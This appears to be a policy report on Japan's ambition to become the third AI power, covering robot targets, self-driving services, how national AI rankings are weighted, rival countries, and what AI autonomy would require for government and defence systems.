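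The robots are to work in 18 fields, among them small-batch manufacturing, shipbuilding, care, farming, policing and defence. The government wants to start with fairly simple jobs that many fields share:

- inspection and carrying, both indoors and outdoors
- cleaning
- loading and stacking goods
- handling objects
- welding, painting and machining

It leaves work that needs dexterous fingers until about 2030. Even the early jobs have unsolved problems, such as finding a position accurately in a narrow passage, picking from an untidy shelf or opening a valve.

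The goal of 10 million AI robots by 2040 is extremely ambitious. Japan had about 450,000 industrial robots in 2024, after half a century of buying them. Reaching the goal would mean adding some 700,000 AI robots a year from 2027, more than the just over 600,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. Japan would then have one AI robot for roughly every six workers. The government's forecast for physical AI investment amounts to at most about 1 million yen per robot, assuming companies spend none of it on research or factories.

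The number of AI robots feasible by 2040 depends largely on what counts as one. A restaurant robot that carries trays is far cheaper than a welding arm, and the ministry's outline of the strategy also covered drones and self-driving vehicles. Under a loose definition, a few million by 2040 is conceivable. Ten million machines that each replace a substantial part of somebody's work looks very unlikely unless prices fall as they did for solar panels, and such a fall would favour the country with the largest factories.

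The accompanying measures are sensible whether or not the target is met. Under the government's policy package for the strategy, public bodies are to be steady early customers in disaster response, construction and defence. This addresses the lack of demand that undermined the earlier strategies. The government also plans a safety certification system, which should matter to care homes that fear being sued if a robot drops a resident. Progress would be easier to judge if the government published annual figures for the number of robots in regular use in each field and the hours they work.

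### Self-driving vehicles

Automated driving has had more commercial use so far than any other kind of physical AI. Japan is home to Toyota, the world's largest carmaker, and was early to legalise automated driving. In 2021 Honda leased out 100 cars that could drive themselves in slow motorway traffic, the first with official approval to let the driver look away from the road. Since April 2023 Japan has permitted Level 4 driving, in which the vehicle needs no human driver within a defined area.

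Services have grown much faster elsewhere. The figures below are for about the end of 2025, when the American and Chinese fleets were expanding quickly.

| | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robotaxi fleets | Waymo, about 2,500 | Pony.ai and Baidu's Apollo Go, over 1,000 each | No commercial fleet |
| Where they run | Five metropolitan areas for Waymo | More than a dozen cities | About ten approved Level 4 sites, mostly buses and shuttles |
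| Rides a week | Over 400,000 for Waymo | 250,000 for Apollo Go | Few, mostly on short fixed routes |
| Human driver | None on Waymo's public rides | None on most Apollo Go rides | Usually present in city trials |

Japan's first Level 4 service, at Eiheiji in Fukui prefecture, used small electric carts that travelled at up to 12 kilometres an hour along two kilometres of a former railway. Nissan's trial in Yokohama in late 2025 was more demanding because it took place in city traffic, but it used only five minivans, each with a safety driver.

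Short fixed routes are easier to automate because the operator can map every metre and keep most other traffic away. They suit Japan's shrinking towns, where bus companies cannot find drivers, and a slow shuttle may help an elderly passenger more than a robotaxi in central Tokyo would. But these routes produce little of the varied data that improves driving software, and Waymo's cars encounter more unusual situations in a day than the Eiheiji carts could in years.

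Waymo began collecting data in Tokyo in April 2025, using drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu. It has also agreed with Toyota to explore working together on self-driving cars. A Waymo service in Tokyo would quickly raise Japan's standing in the use of driverless vehicles, but the recordings from Tokyo's streets would help improve an American company's software.

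## The other contenders for third place

Several other countries claim third place or aim for it. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants his country to become "a true top-three AI power", according to Digital Today. The British government's AI plan of January 2025 describes the United Kingdom as the world's third-largest AI market. When the head of the International Monetary Fund placed India in a second group of AI countries at Davos in January 2026, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, replied that Stanford ranked India third. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, wants to become the third-largest AI provider after American and Chinese firms. Most of these claims have some basis, because the ranking depends heavily on what people count.

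### How a national ranking is built

A composite index combines many indicators into one score for each country. The indicators come in different units, so researchers first convert them to a common scale, usually from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

They then multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

Because the United States is so far ahead in AI, this conversion shrinks the gaps between the other countries. In 2024, private investment in AI companies was $109.1 billion in the United States, $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom and $0.9 billion in Japan. If the lowest value is zero, the United Kingdom scores 4 and Japan 1, a difference of only three points even though the United Kingdom raised five times as much. Researchers can reduce this effect by taking logarithms first. With a floor of $100 million, the United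 Kingdom then scores 54 and Japan 31. Investment can therefore decide which country ranks third when researchers use logarithms, but it hardly affects the ranking when they don't.

Another choice is between totals and figures per head. South Korea leads the world in AI patents per 100,000 people, with 14.31, and Luxembourg comes second with 12.25. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, so its rate amounts to only about 80 patents. Per-head figures are useful for judging how innovative a society is, but a government that wants bargaining power probably cares more about totals.

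Some indicators in Stanford's country ranking have little to do with technical strength. The 42 indicators include the number of AI laws a country has passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). South Korea passed 17 AI-related bills between 2016 and 2025, the second most in the G20.

### Japan's place in the latest rankings

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked the United Kingdom third in November 2024, the United Arab Emirates fifth, France sixth, South Korea seventh and Japan ninth, according to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*.

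The order had changed considerably by the next edition, in late 2025. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India and 17.24 for South Korea, with the United Kingdom fifth. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* also places India ahead of Japan. Japan was probably ninth again, with a score of about 16. Only about one point out of 100 separated fourth place from ninth, so a small improvement could move Japan up five places, but it would need over five more points to catch India. Stanford planned another update by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026), but does not seem to have released it by early December.

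The newest index is the World Digital and AI Ranking, published in November 2026 by IMD, a Swiss business school. *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that Japan came 19th of 70 economies and South Korea 10th. The United States was first, Singapore second and Canada fifth. China was only seventh, so the country ranked next after both the United States and China came eighth.

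IMD tries to measure how well an economy can develop, adopt, deploy and govern digital technology and AI to create lasting value, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong ranks 4th in Asia in digital, AI competitiveness* (2026). This favours small, well-run countries. The Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026) describes a new method with 88 indicators in five groups and cautions against comparing the results directly with IMD's 2025 ranking. A country's rank can vary widely between groups. South Korea was third for technology and infrastructure but 27th for governance, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Climbs to 10th in 2026 IMD World Digital and AI* (2026).

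A Chinese state institute publishes a third index, which covers 46 countries. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that the United States scored 78.44 in July 2026, China 60.49 and the third-placed country, which is not named, about 40. China has 77 percent of the American score in the Chinese index but only 47 percent in Stanford's. The institute also looked at embodied AI, which is close to what Japan calls physical AI, the field where Japan hopes to do best. The United States and China produced 59.9 percent of the papers and had 65 percent of the leading companies, followed by Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. If the institute listed them in order, Japan was fifth.

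| Index | First three | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, 2025 | United States, China, India | Probably 9th |
| IMD, 2026 | United States, Singapore, Netherlands | 19th |
| Chinese state institute, 2026 | United States, China, unnamed | Not reported |
| Tortoise Media, 2024 | United States, China, Singapore | Below 10th |
| UN innovation index, 2026 | Switzerland, Sweden, United States | 11th to 15th |

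The last index covers innovation in general and is a poor guide to AI. *中国位居2026全球创新指数第十* (金, 2026) reports that no new country entered the top 15 that year. Japan was 12th in 2025 and outside the top ten in 2026, so the table gives its 2026 rank as 11th to 15th.

### Counting notable models

The simplest evidence for a third place is the number of notable models that each country released in 2025:

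| Place | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 50 |
| China | 30 |
| South Korea | 5 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | 1 each |

South Korea's science ministry publicised this result, and The Korea Times (2026) reported that the country had risen from fourth place the year before. LG AI Research made four of the five models, according to Stanford HAI, so the country's third place depended on one company.

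Stanford takes these counts from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically important or being highly cited. The choice is somewhat arbitrary. France has only one model in the count, for example, although the French company Mistral released several well-known ones in 2025. A model counts for every country where one of its authors works, so some models may count twice.

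Japan does not appear on the chart, but it may still have had notable models, because Stanford shows only a "select group" of places. Those places account for at most 89 of the 95 models on Epoch's list for the year, so at least six came from elsewhere or had no recorded country. If all six were Japanese, which is unlikely, Japan would have beaten South Korea. Stanford also used the list as of February 12, 2026, and Epoch often adds older models later. Still, the best models trained from scratch in Japan are about two years behind the frontier, so few of them can have advanced the state of the art.

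### South Korea

South Korea probably has the best claim to third place. It is the only contender that makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix sells more than half of that memory worldwide, and Samsung makes 2-nanometre chips, which Japan's Rapidus is still trying to produce. Two South Korean start-ups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design AI accelerators.

South Korea's government also buys processors on a larger scale than Japan's. With its 2025 budget it bought about 13,000 Nvidia chips, about 10,000 of them Blackwells. One Blackwell chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the purchase equals about 26,000 H100s, slightly more than Japan's three best-documented machines combined. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, most of them for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. If all were Blackwell chips, they would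 equal about 600,000 H100s, but the deliveries run to 2030.

In 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to build national foundation models and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. The best-known result is LG's 236-billion-parameter K-EXAONE, from around the turn of 2026. In LG's own tests it did slightly better than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Japan's LLM-jp-4, from April 2026, only about matched the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver's cloud company, partly because its model used a component that Alibaba had trained. South Korea has been much stricter than Japan about what counts as domestic, since Japan subsidised Rakuten's model, which almost certainly came from DeepSeek.

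Funding and talent are South Korea's weaker points. Its AI companies raised $1.3 billion from private investors in 2024, not much more than Japanese ones, and more AI specialists leave the country than arrive. The government has responded by tripling its AI budget for 2026 to about 10 trillion won ($7 billion), a very large sum for a country with well under half of Japan's population.

### The United Kingdom

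Britain's case for third place rests on money and researchers. AI companies in the United Kingdom raised $28.2 billion between 2013 and 2024, nearly five times as much as Japanese ones, and the Chinese institute found another large increase in venture investment in 2025. According to 金, the country has 2,133 start-ups in fields such as chips, robotics and life sciences, more than any country except the United States and China.

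Foreign companies own much of what makes Britain strong in AI, though. Google DeepMind, which helps to build Gemini, is based in London but belongs to Alphabet. SoftBank owns most of Arm and all of Graphcore, and in 2024 it led a $1.05 billion investment in Wayve, a London developer of self-driving software. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in its cars from fiscal 2027. All of this would count as British in a ranking by location, but some of it would count as Japanese in a ranking by ownership.

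Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, which makes it slightly smaller than Japan's ABCI 3.0. Nvidia said in September 2025 that its partners would install up to 120,000 Blackwell chips in Britain by the end of 2026. That target looks optimistic, since OpenAI paused its British data-centre project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation.

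### France

France has Mistral, the strongest model developer among the countries competing for third place, except perhaps South Korea's LG. Mistral trained its 675-billion-parameter Large 3 model, released in December 2025, from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer has about twice as many of these chips, so Japan already had enough computing power to train such a model, but it lacked a team with Mistral's experience and money. Mistral raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025, more than all Japanese AI companies combined raised that year.

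The company is also building a computing site south of Paris, for which it announced 18,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 40,000 H100s. Electricity should be less of a problem than in Japan or Britain, because French nuclear power stations produce more than the country uses. President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of AI investment in February 2025. Much of it was to come from Canadian and Emirati investors and go to data centres, so the total partly measures how attractive France is to foreign investors.

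France is weaker in chips and in private investment outside Mistral. STMicroelectronics makes chips and Soitec makes specialised wafers, but neither company is central to AI accelerators. Macron has mostly promised that France will lead Europe and offer an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers, a more modest goal than third place in the world.

### India

India ranks higher than any other contender in Stanford's 2025 ranking, largely because of how many software developers it has and how much its people use AI. These are real advantages, but they do not make India the third most capable developer of AI systems, and it does not appear on the chart of notable models.

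India's government gives developers cheap access to more than 38,000 processors of various types. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, used this programme to train a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch, which it presented in February 2026. The model is larger than any recent one trained from scratch in Japan. But the whole programme has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, roughly what Noetra can receive from the Japanese state in an average year.

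Private AI investment in India came to $1.2 billion in 2024. American companies have promised far more for data centres there, including $15 billion from Google for a site at Visakhapatnam. India designs many chips for foreign firms and is building its first large chip factories, but these will make older types. It also loses more AI researchers than it gains.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has little AI industry or domestic AI talent, but it has energy and very large state funds. With American partners, it is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of up to 5 GW, the first 200 MW of which were due in 2026. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. The UAE could therefore easily overtake Japan in the amount of computing power located in the country.

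This computing power depends on American export licences, and much of the campus is for American companies. The campus is also at risk of attack. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the country in March 2026. Researchers at the state's AI university first built a reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen, then trained their own base model with 70 billion parameters. In 2017, the government set a goal of being among the world's leaders in AI by 2031.

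### Canada

Canada helped to invent modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton did much of their best-known work there, but American companies built the largest businesses on it. Canada still attracted more private AI investment than Japan, with $15.3 billion between 2013 and 2024.

Canada's main model developer is Cohere, which sells to companies and governments. Its Command A model, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and can run on two processors, so customers can keep it on their own premises. The federal government promised 2 billion Canadian dollars for domestic computing in 2024, but Canada's public AI machines are still fairly small. The country has some chip packaging but no advanced fabrication. Canadian governments have tended to stress research, safety and domestic control, and have not made third place an official goal.

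### The European Union as a bloc

If the European Union counts as one competitor, it probably has a stronger claim to third place than any of these countries. Companies in Sweden, France and Germany alone raised nearly $9 billion for AI in 2024, about as much as those in China. The bloc also has Mistral; ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners; and Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Commission wants several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

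But member states compete for these sites, and a French minister cannot direct a German company's purchases. Japan's goal doesn't specify which kinds of competitor count, so Japanese officials could leave the EU out. That might be reasonable in a ranking of countries, but it would be harder to justify in a comparison of bargaining power, because the EU negotiates on trade as one body.

The table below uses investment totals from Stanford's previous index, and "planned" includes chips that a buyer has announced or may buy.

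| | Stanford tool, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2013–24 | Domestic model | Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Strength in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4th | $9.0 billion | K-EXAONE, 236 billion parameters | 26,000 from one state purchase | Memory, fabrication |
| United Kingdom | 5th | $28.2 billion | Part of Google's Gemini | 5,400 in Isambard-AI | Processor designs |
| France | About 12th | $11.1 billion | Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | 40,000 planned by Mistral | Specialised chips and wafers |
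| India | 3rd | $11.3 billion | Sarvam, 105 billion | Over 38,000 chips of mixed types | Design engineers |
| UAE | About 8th | Mostly state funds | K2-V2, 70 billion | 80,000 planned by G42 | None |
| Canada | About 10th | $15.3 billion | Command A, 111 billion | Small research clusters | Packaging |
| European Union | Not ranked as a bloc | Over $30 billion | Mistral Large 3 | 24,000 in JUPITER | EUV scanners |
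| Japan | Probably 9th | $5.9 billion | PLaMo 3 base model, 31 billion | 22,000 in three machines | Materials, machines |

### Ranking three countries in two ways

Four indicators are enough to show how much the ranking of Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom depends on the weights. Two of them, notable models and private investment, favour countries that develop AI models. The other two, new factory robots and leading positions in the AI chip supply chain, favour industrial countries. The supply chain indicator is the number of steps, out of fourteen from processor design to final testing, in which a country's companies are among the leading suppliers.

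| | Japan | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 0 (assumed) | 5 | 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 44,500 | 30,600 | 2,500 |
| Supply-chain steps | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The best of the three countries scores 100 on each indicator and the others score in proportion, so South Korea scores 69 on robots. The first set of weights gives 40 percent each to models and investment and 10 percent each to robots and supply chains. Japan's total is then:

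0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 28

The second set swaps the weights.

| Total score | Japan | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights favouring models | 28 | 60 | 49 |
| Weights favouring industry | 82 | 48 | 14 |
| Equal weights | 55 | 54 | 31 |

Japan moves from last to first, while South Korea is never worse than second. With equal weights the two practically tie.

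The choice of indicator can matter as much as the weights. Counting steps treats Ajinomoto's insulating film as equal to SK Hynix's memory, although customers spend far more on the memory. If the last indicator counted only advanced fabrication and high-bandwidth memory, South Korea would score 100 and Japan 0. South Korea would then win by about 80 to 42, even with the weights that favour industry. The Japanese government could defend either indicator, so its choice would be more convincing if it chose before knowing the result.

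### Japan's official indicators

The Japanese government is now choosing how to measure its progress. In its July 2026 draft of the Second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office promised to set benchmarks, monitor them and revise the plan every year for the time being. The draft did not name the benchmarks. The first plan had a few rough targets, including AI use by 80 percent of the population.

The Cabinet Office has given the job to a working group of six experts, including Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. According to 日本時事新聞, the group was due to first meet in November 2026 and to settle the indicators and monitoring methods by the end of March 2027. It does not seem to have announced any decision by early December. The Cabinet is therefore likely to adopt the third-place goal about three months before the group decides what to measure. The next AI plan is due around June 2027.

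Officials have asked the group whether the current indicators are suitable and how to measure changes in the way organisations work, since a company can adopt AI and use it only to take minutes. These are sensible questions for a plan about using AI, but the answers may not help much in comparing Japan with South Korea. For that, the group would also need some indicators that other countries publish, such as each country's computing power or its models' scores on the same tests.

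The group is also considering whether to make combined public and private investment an official indicator. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), one expert told the government at an earlier meeting in April 2026 that nobody had worked out how much more Japan needed to invest. Another doubted that Japan could win by competing directly with countries that were years ahead and had far larger budgets. If the group chooses investment, it should count money already spent, not forecasts like the government's 370 trillion yen.

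## What AI autonomy would require

A country could rank third in any of these indexes and still lose most of its AI services if American companies stopped supplying them. The November outline therefore has a second aim, to reduce reliance on foreign AI. Japanese officials and politicians have pursued this aim under several names but have not said how much reliance would be too much.

### Autonomy, sovereignty and self-sufficiency

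The usual term in Japanese economic security policy is 自律 (*jiritsu*), autonomy in the sense of governing oneself. The word 自立, pronounced the same way, means standing on one's own feet and is closer to self-sufficiency. "Sovereignty" is 主権 (*shuken*), the word for a state's supreme authority. The Cabinet Office used it in the term ＡＩ主権 ("AI Sovereignty") in its Japanese summary of the draft Second AI Basic Plan. ソブリンAI, "sovereign AI", comes from English and usually means a model that a country has trained for itself.

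*AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), from the AI subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, argues that owning a general-purpose domestic model is not enough, and rejects complete self-sufficiency as "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism". It calls for Japan to have control, alternatives and resistance to disruption in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, and to use the world's best technology elsewhere. But it also asks how to build a nation whose chips, compute, data and power are "not in the hands of other countries". That is much harder, and Japan cannot achieve it while it buys nearly all its AI processors from American companies.

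The Cabinet adopted most of the party's approach two months later. The Cabinet Office calls the goal "open" AI sovereignty because Japan would divide the work with like-minded countries and keep its systems compatible with theirs. The priority areas are government, defence and critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office also wants autonomy for "the entire ecosystem from minerals to software", which is realistic only if that ecosystem includes foreign suppliers, such as Australian mines and Dutch makers of lithography scanners.

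Press accounts of the November outline put more weight on domestic industry. According to the Sankei report that 洪 summarises, the government would develop Japanese industry to make the country more autonomous and indispensable. 오 also mentions an independent base of technology and production. But the outline also proposes "collective resilience", in which Japan and like-minded countries find alternative suppliers together. This was mainly a response to China's limits on rare earths.

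Cooperation with like-minded countries works less well for AI than for metals. If China withholds a metal, Japan can turn to friendly countries, but in AI its closest ally, the United States, is also its largest supplier, so more cooperation could deepen that dependence. Europe, South Korea and Canada could reduce it somewhat, but none of them offers a full substitute for American processors and models.

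### Testing each layer

If a foreign supplier cut Japan off, Japan's autonomy would depend on whether it could keep running its existing systems, switch to another supplier, inspect and adapt the systems it uses, and eventually build a replacement. The answers vary greatly by layer, and those below are rough judgements for late 2026.

| Layer | Keep running | Switch supplier | Inspect and adapt | Build a replacement |
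|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Weeks on stored gas, longer on other sources | Yes, at a higher price | Yes | Slowly, with reactors and renewables |
| Chips | Several years | Between American companies only | Very little | Unlikely before 2030 |
| Data centres and cloud | Domestic services yes, foreign ones no | Partly | Only with domestic or open-source software | Within a few years |
| Models | Yes if downloaded, no if rented | Yes | Open-weight models only | Yes, but about two years behind |
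| Data | Yes, if Japan holds a copy | Depends on file formats | Yes | Yes for factory data, hardly for web text |
| Applications | Only if the layers beneath still work | Usually, after some rewriting | Yes, with the source code | Yes |

Energy is a more urgent weakness than most discussions of AI policy suggest. Gas-fired plants generate about a third of Japan's electricity, and almost all of their fuel is imported. Liquefied gas slowly boils off in storage, so power companies keep only two or three weeks' supply. A blockade would therefore affect data centres much sooner than a ban on chip exports to Japan would. But the gas comes from Australia, Malaysia, the United States and several other countries, so no single supplier could do the same damage by halting exports.

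The Nvidia processors Japan has already installed will keep working for years without Nvidia's permission, although American lawmakers have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Japan would struggle to replace Nvidia as a supplier, because AMD and Google are American too and the main alternative from another country is Huawei, which the Japanese government would be very unlikely to accept.

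A cloud service can depend on an American company even when its servers are in Japan. Fujitsu, for instance, runs Oracle's cloud software in its own Japanese data centres and sells the result as a sovereign cloud. If Oracle withdrew, Fujitsu's staff could probably keep the service going for a while, but they would get no more security updates. Storing data in Japan also does not necessarily keep it from American authorities, who can order an American provider to hand over data that it stores abroad under the CLOUD Act of 2018.

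A downloaded model is safer than a rented one unless it runs on a foreign cloud, in which case it stops when the cloud does. A Japanese-branded application that relies on an American model likewise stops if that model becomes unavailable. A ministry that wants to know how autonomous a service is therefore has to trace everything the service depends on, down to the processors.

No country passes every test, so complete autonomy would be an odd standard to apply to Japan alone. The United States needs Taiwanese factories and Japanese photoresist, and China makes do with weaker processors.

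### GENAI and the government's cloud

GENAI, the Japanese government's AI platform, is the best example of AI autonomy in practice. The Digital Agency built it for its own staff in 2025, and the government has since made it available to 180,000 employees, mainly in central ministries. The Cabinet Office says it embodies AI sovereignty because civil servants can choose and run AI without depending too much on one company or model.

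The early platform ran on Amazon's cloud, with Anthropic's Claude among its models. In October 2025 the Digital Agency announced it would also work with OpenAI. In March 2026 it selected seven Japanese models for a trial, including NTT's tsuzumi 2, NEC's cotomi v3 and a PLaMo model from Preferred Networks. At least two of the seven had foreign origins. ELYZA built its model on Meta's Llama, and Fujitsu developed its Takane model with the Canadian company Cohere.

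Those origins matter less than they would in a contest over who can train a model, since neither Meta nor Cohere could easily stop a copy that runs on Japanese servers. Whether civil servants can do their real work with the Japanese models matters more. If 95 percent of requests go to American models because they are better, offering seven Japanese models provides little protection. The Digital Agency could publish the share of requests that each model handles, which would be a better indicator of autonomy than the number of models.

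The government also plans to release GENAI as open-source software so that local governments can run and modify it. This should help at the application layer, where a city could otherwise be tied to one vendor's product.

The cloud underneath depends more on foreign companies. The Digital Agency approves providers for the Government Cloud, the shared service for ministries and municipalities, against several hundred technical and security requirements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were the first to qualify. In 2023 the agency added one Japanese provider, Sakura Internet, on condition that it met all the requirements by March 2026. These requirements keep out weak products, but they also favour companies that already offer hundreds of cloud functions.

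In 2022 the government designated cloud software as a critical product under the Economic Security Promotion Act, which allowed the economy ministry to subsidise processors for domestic providers. The ministry has therefore been paying to build Japanese capacity while another part of the government has set entry requirements that few Japanese companies could meet. The two policies are compatible if the subsidised companies eventually qualify and ministries buy from them.

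### An American provider withdraws

Suppose a Japanese ministry uses an American model to run a staff chatbot, an AI agent that checks subsidy applications, and a search tool that finds passages in the ministry's files. The model runs on an American cloud provider's servers near Tokyo. The developer then stops serving the Japanese government.

This is unlikely, but something similar has happened. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a large Russian shareholder, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara was operating legally in India and had paid for its licences, but it lost its email. It went to court, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

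#### Within a day

Every request to the model returns an error. Chat is easy to restore if the platform offers other models, and most staff could be working again by the afternoon. The agent is harder to restore because its developers wrote its instructions for one model and tested how that model called the ministry's databases. Another model might misread a rule or leave a field empty, so officials would have to check applications by hand until the new model had been tested.

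The search tool may fail without the model that indexed the ministry's files. Such tools often convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so if the ministry used the American company's model to make them, it would have to convert all its files again with another one. It would also lose any version of the American model that it had paid to customise, since developers of closed models do not hand over the parameters.

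All this assumes that the cloud provider keeps working. If it withdrew too, the ministry could lose its login system and perhaps the only complete copy of its files.

#### Within a month

If only one company has withdrawn, the ministry can switch to another American model, which solves most of the problem, except for the agent. A larger change may take months. When President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, he gave those that depended on them most, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so, even though the Pentagon had several other American suppliers.

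If Washington had barred all American AI services, the Japanese government would have to run its own models, and the number of processors would become important. Assume that 180,000 employees each make 20 requests in an eight-hour day, that an average answer takes 2,000 tokens, and that demand at the busiest time is twice the average:

180,000 × 20 × 2,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds × 2 = 500,000 tokens a second

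DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight Nvidia H800 processors, a version of the H100 for China, produced about 14,800 tokens a second with its V3 and R1 models. The government would need 34 such servers to write the answers. If each request contained 5,000 tokens of documents and instructions, reading them would take another 17 servers by DeepSeek's figures. Together, the servers would have about 400 processors, or 7 percent of the capacity of ABCI 3.0, the national AI machine.

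Japan could probably keep a chat service running for its entire central government, but agents would be harder to support because they work through many steps and use far more tokens. If they used ten times as many, serving the same employees would take around 4,000 processors, or two thirds of ABCI 3.0. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers would also need processors that month, and Japan has not published an order of priority among these users.

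The quality would depend on which model the government had chosen. A copy of Amazon's open-weight Ergo, downloaded beforehand, would be about six months behind the frontier, and a model trained from scratch in Japan would be further behind. Either could summarise meeting minutes adequately, but an agent that needed the best available model might not work well enough to use.

#### Within two years

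Processors would gradually fail. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions caused by faults in the processors or their memory. That is equivalent to about 9 percent of the processors a year, so a service with 400 would lose perhaps 70 in two years. The losses could be lower, because many of these faults are repairable and answering questions may strain the hardware less than training does. Seventy spares at $25,000 each would cost less than $2 million.

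Stored chips therefore protect cheaply against breakdowns, but storing enough to cover growing needs would be expensive. If the ministry's needs rose as fast as the world's stock of AI compute, it would need nearly seven times as many processors after two years. Buying the additional 2,300 in advance would cost nearly $60 million, and most would be out of date before they were needed. It makes more sense for researchers to use such machines in normal times, under contracts that let the government take them over in an emergency.

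The models would also become outdated, because American and Chinese developers would make two more years of progress. Japan would depend on whoever still published open weights. If the United States had also stopped selling processors, Noetra could not equip its planned computing site, so the main project to build a Japanese replacement would be short of compute.

| Preparation | After a day | After a month | After two years |
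|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model, already tested | Chat continues, at lower quality | Agents return as staff retest them | Japan needs a successor from somebody |
| Spare processors | No difference | They absorb some extra demand | They replace broken ones |
| A domestic cloud with copies of the data | Files and logins survive | The ministry can rebuild its services | Growth still requires foreign processors |

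Copying the data is the most useful of these preparations, because without copies the ministry has nothing to rebuild from. It is also cheap and requires no advanced AI.

### The Defence Ministry's rules

On November 27, 2026, two days after the LDP approved the security outline, the defence ministry published its Defense AI Vision, the most practical Japanese document on autonomy so far. According to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026), the ministry wants to decide for itself when to update, improve, stop or move a system, even if a foreign company supplies it. Before buying a system, officials are to check whether they can take out the data and specifications when the contract ends and use them elsewhere.

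The ministry says autonomy does not mean making everything in Japan. It will compare Japanese and foreign products on performance, safety and continuity of supply. Buyers are also to count the full cost of a system, including updates, repeated testing and the staff who check its output. The ministry will look for ways to keep unmanned vehicles and logistics running when communications fail or the AI is unavailable.

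These rules cover most of what the civilian ministry in the example would have needed. They do less to ensure that Japan can build a replacement. The ministry has left the budget and timetable to a later implementation plan. The data clause will be hard to enforce against a supplier with no close competitor. If the ministry badly wants an American targeting system, the seller can probably refuse to reveal how it works.

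AI autonomy also conflicts with Japan's alliance with the United States. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo report, mentions both the wish to avoid excessive dependence on particular vendors and the pursuit of interoperability with allies. Forces can exchange data through a common standard without buying the same product, but buying the same product is often quicker. Once Japanese and American commanders share a system, replacing it raises diplomatic as well as technical issues.

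The defence ministry seems to accept this for now. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, it plans to use existing foreign technology to quickly introduce a system for combining data, selecting targets and supporting decisions, while it strengthens domestic technology. It also asks for a high-security "sovereign cloud" and an "AI orchestrator", which is presumably software that coordinates several models. A Chinese report on Sina, citing the newspaper Yomiuri, describes a plan with domestic AI as the core of the Self-Defense Forces' command system and foreign AI alongside it. The two accounts are consistent if the ministry starts with foreign products and replaces the core later. Replacing military software has often proved difficult, because each year of use adds procedures and training that depend on the original product.

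### Models that Japan cannot download

The dependence is greatest in cyber defence. Japan's Cabinet Office plans to use the most capable AI models to look for weaknesses in the government's critical systems, as part of a package called Project YATA-Shield. Some of those models are not on general sale. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that apply for it, such as those in cybersecurity.

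Japan cannot download such a model or inspect its parameters, and the developer or the American government can end Japan's access. Domestic and open-weight models are not yet a good substitute. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested how well models could develop code for cyberattacks, a skill that also helps defenders find weaknesses. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 out of 16 points and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, according to 日本時事新聞. Neither was the strongest model of its kind by November.

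Even so, this is a good reason to seek access, because the benefits remain after access ends. If a restricted model finds a security flaw in a tax system and engineers fix it, the fix remains after the developer withdraws the model. Attackers may get open-weight models of similar ability some months later, so it is valuable to have that time to fix flaws. Japan should be more cautious about systems that depend on such a model every day.

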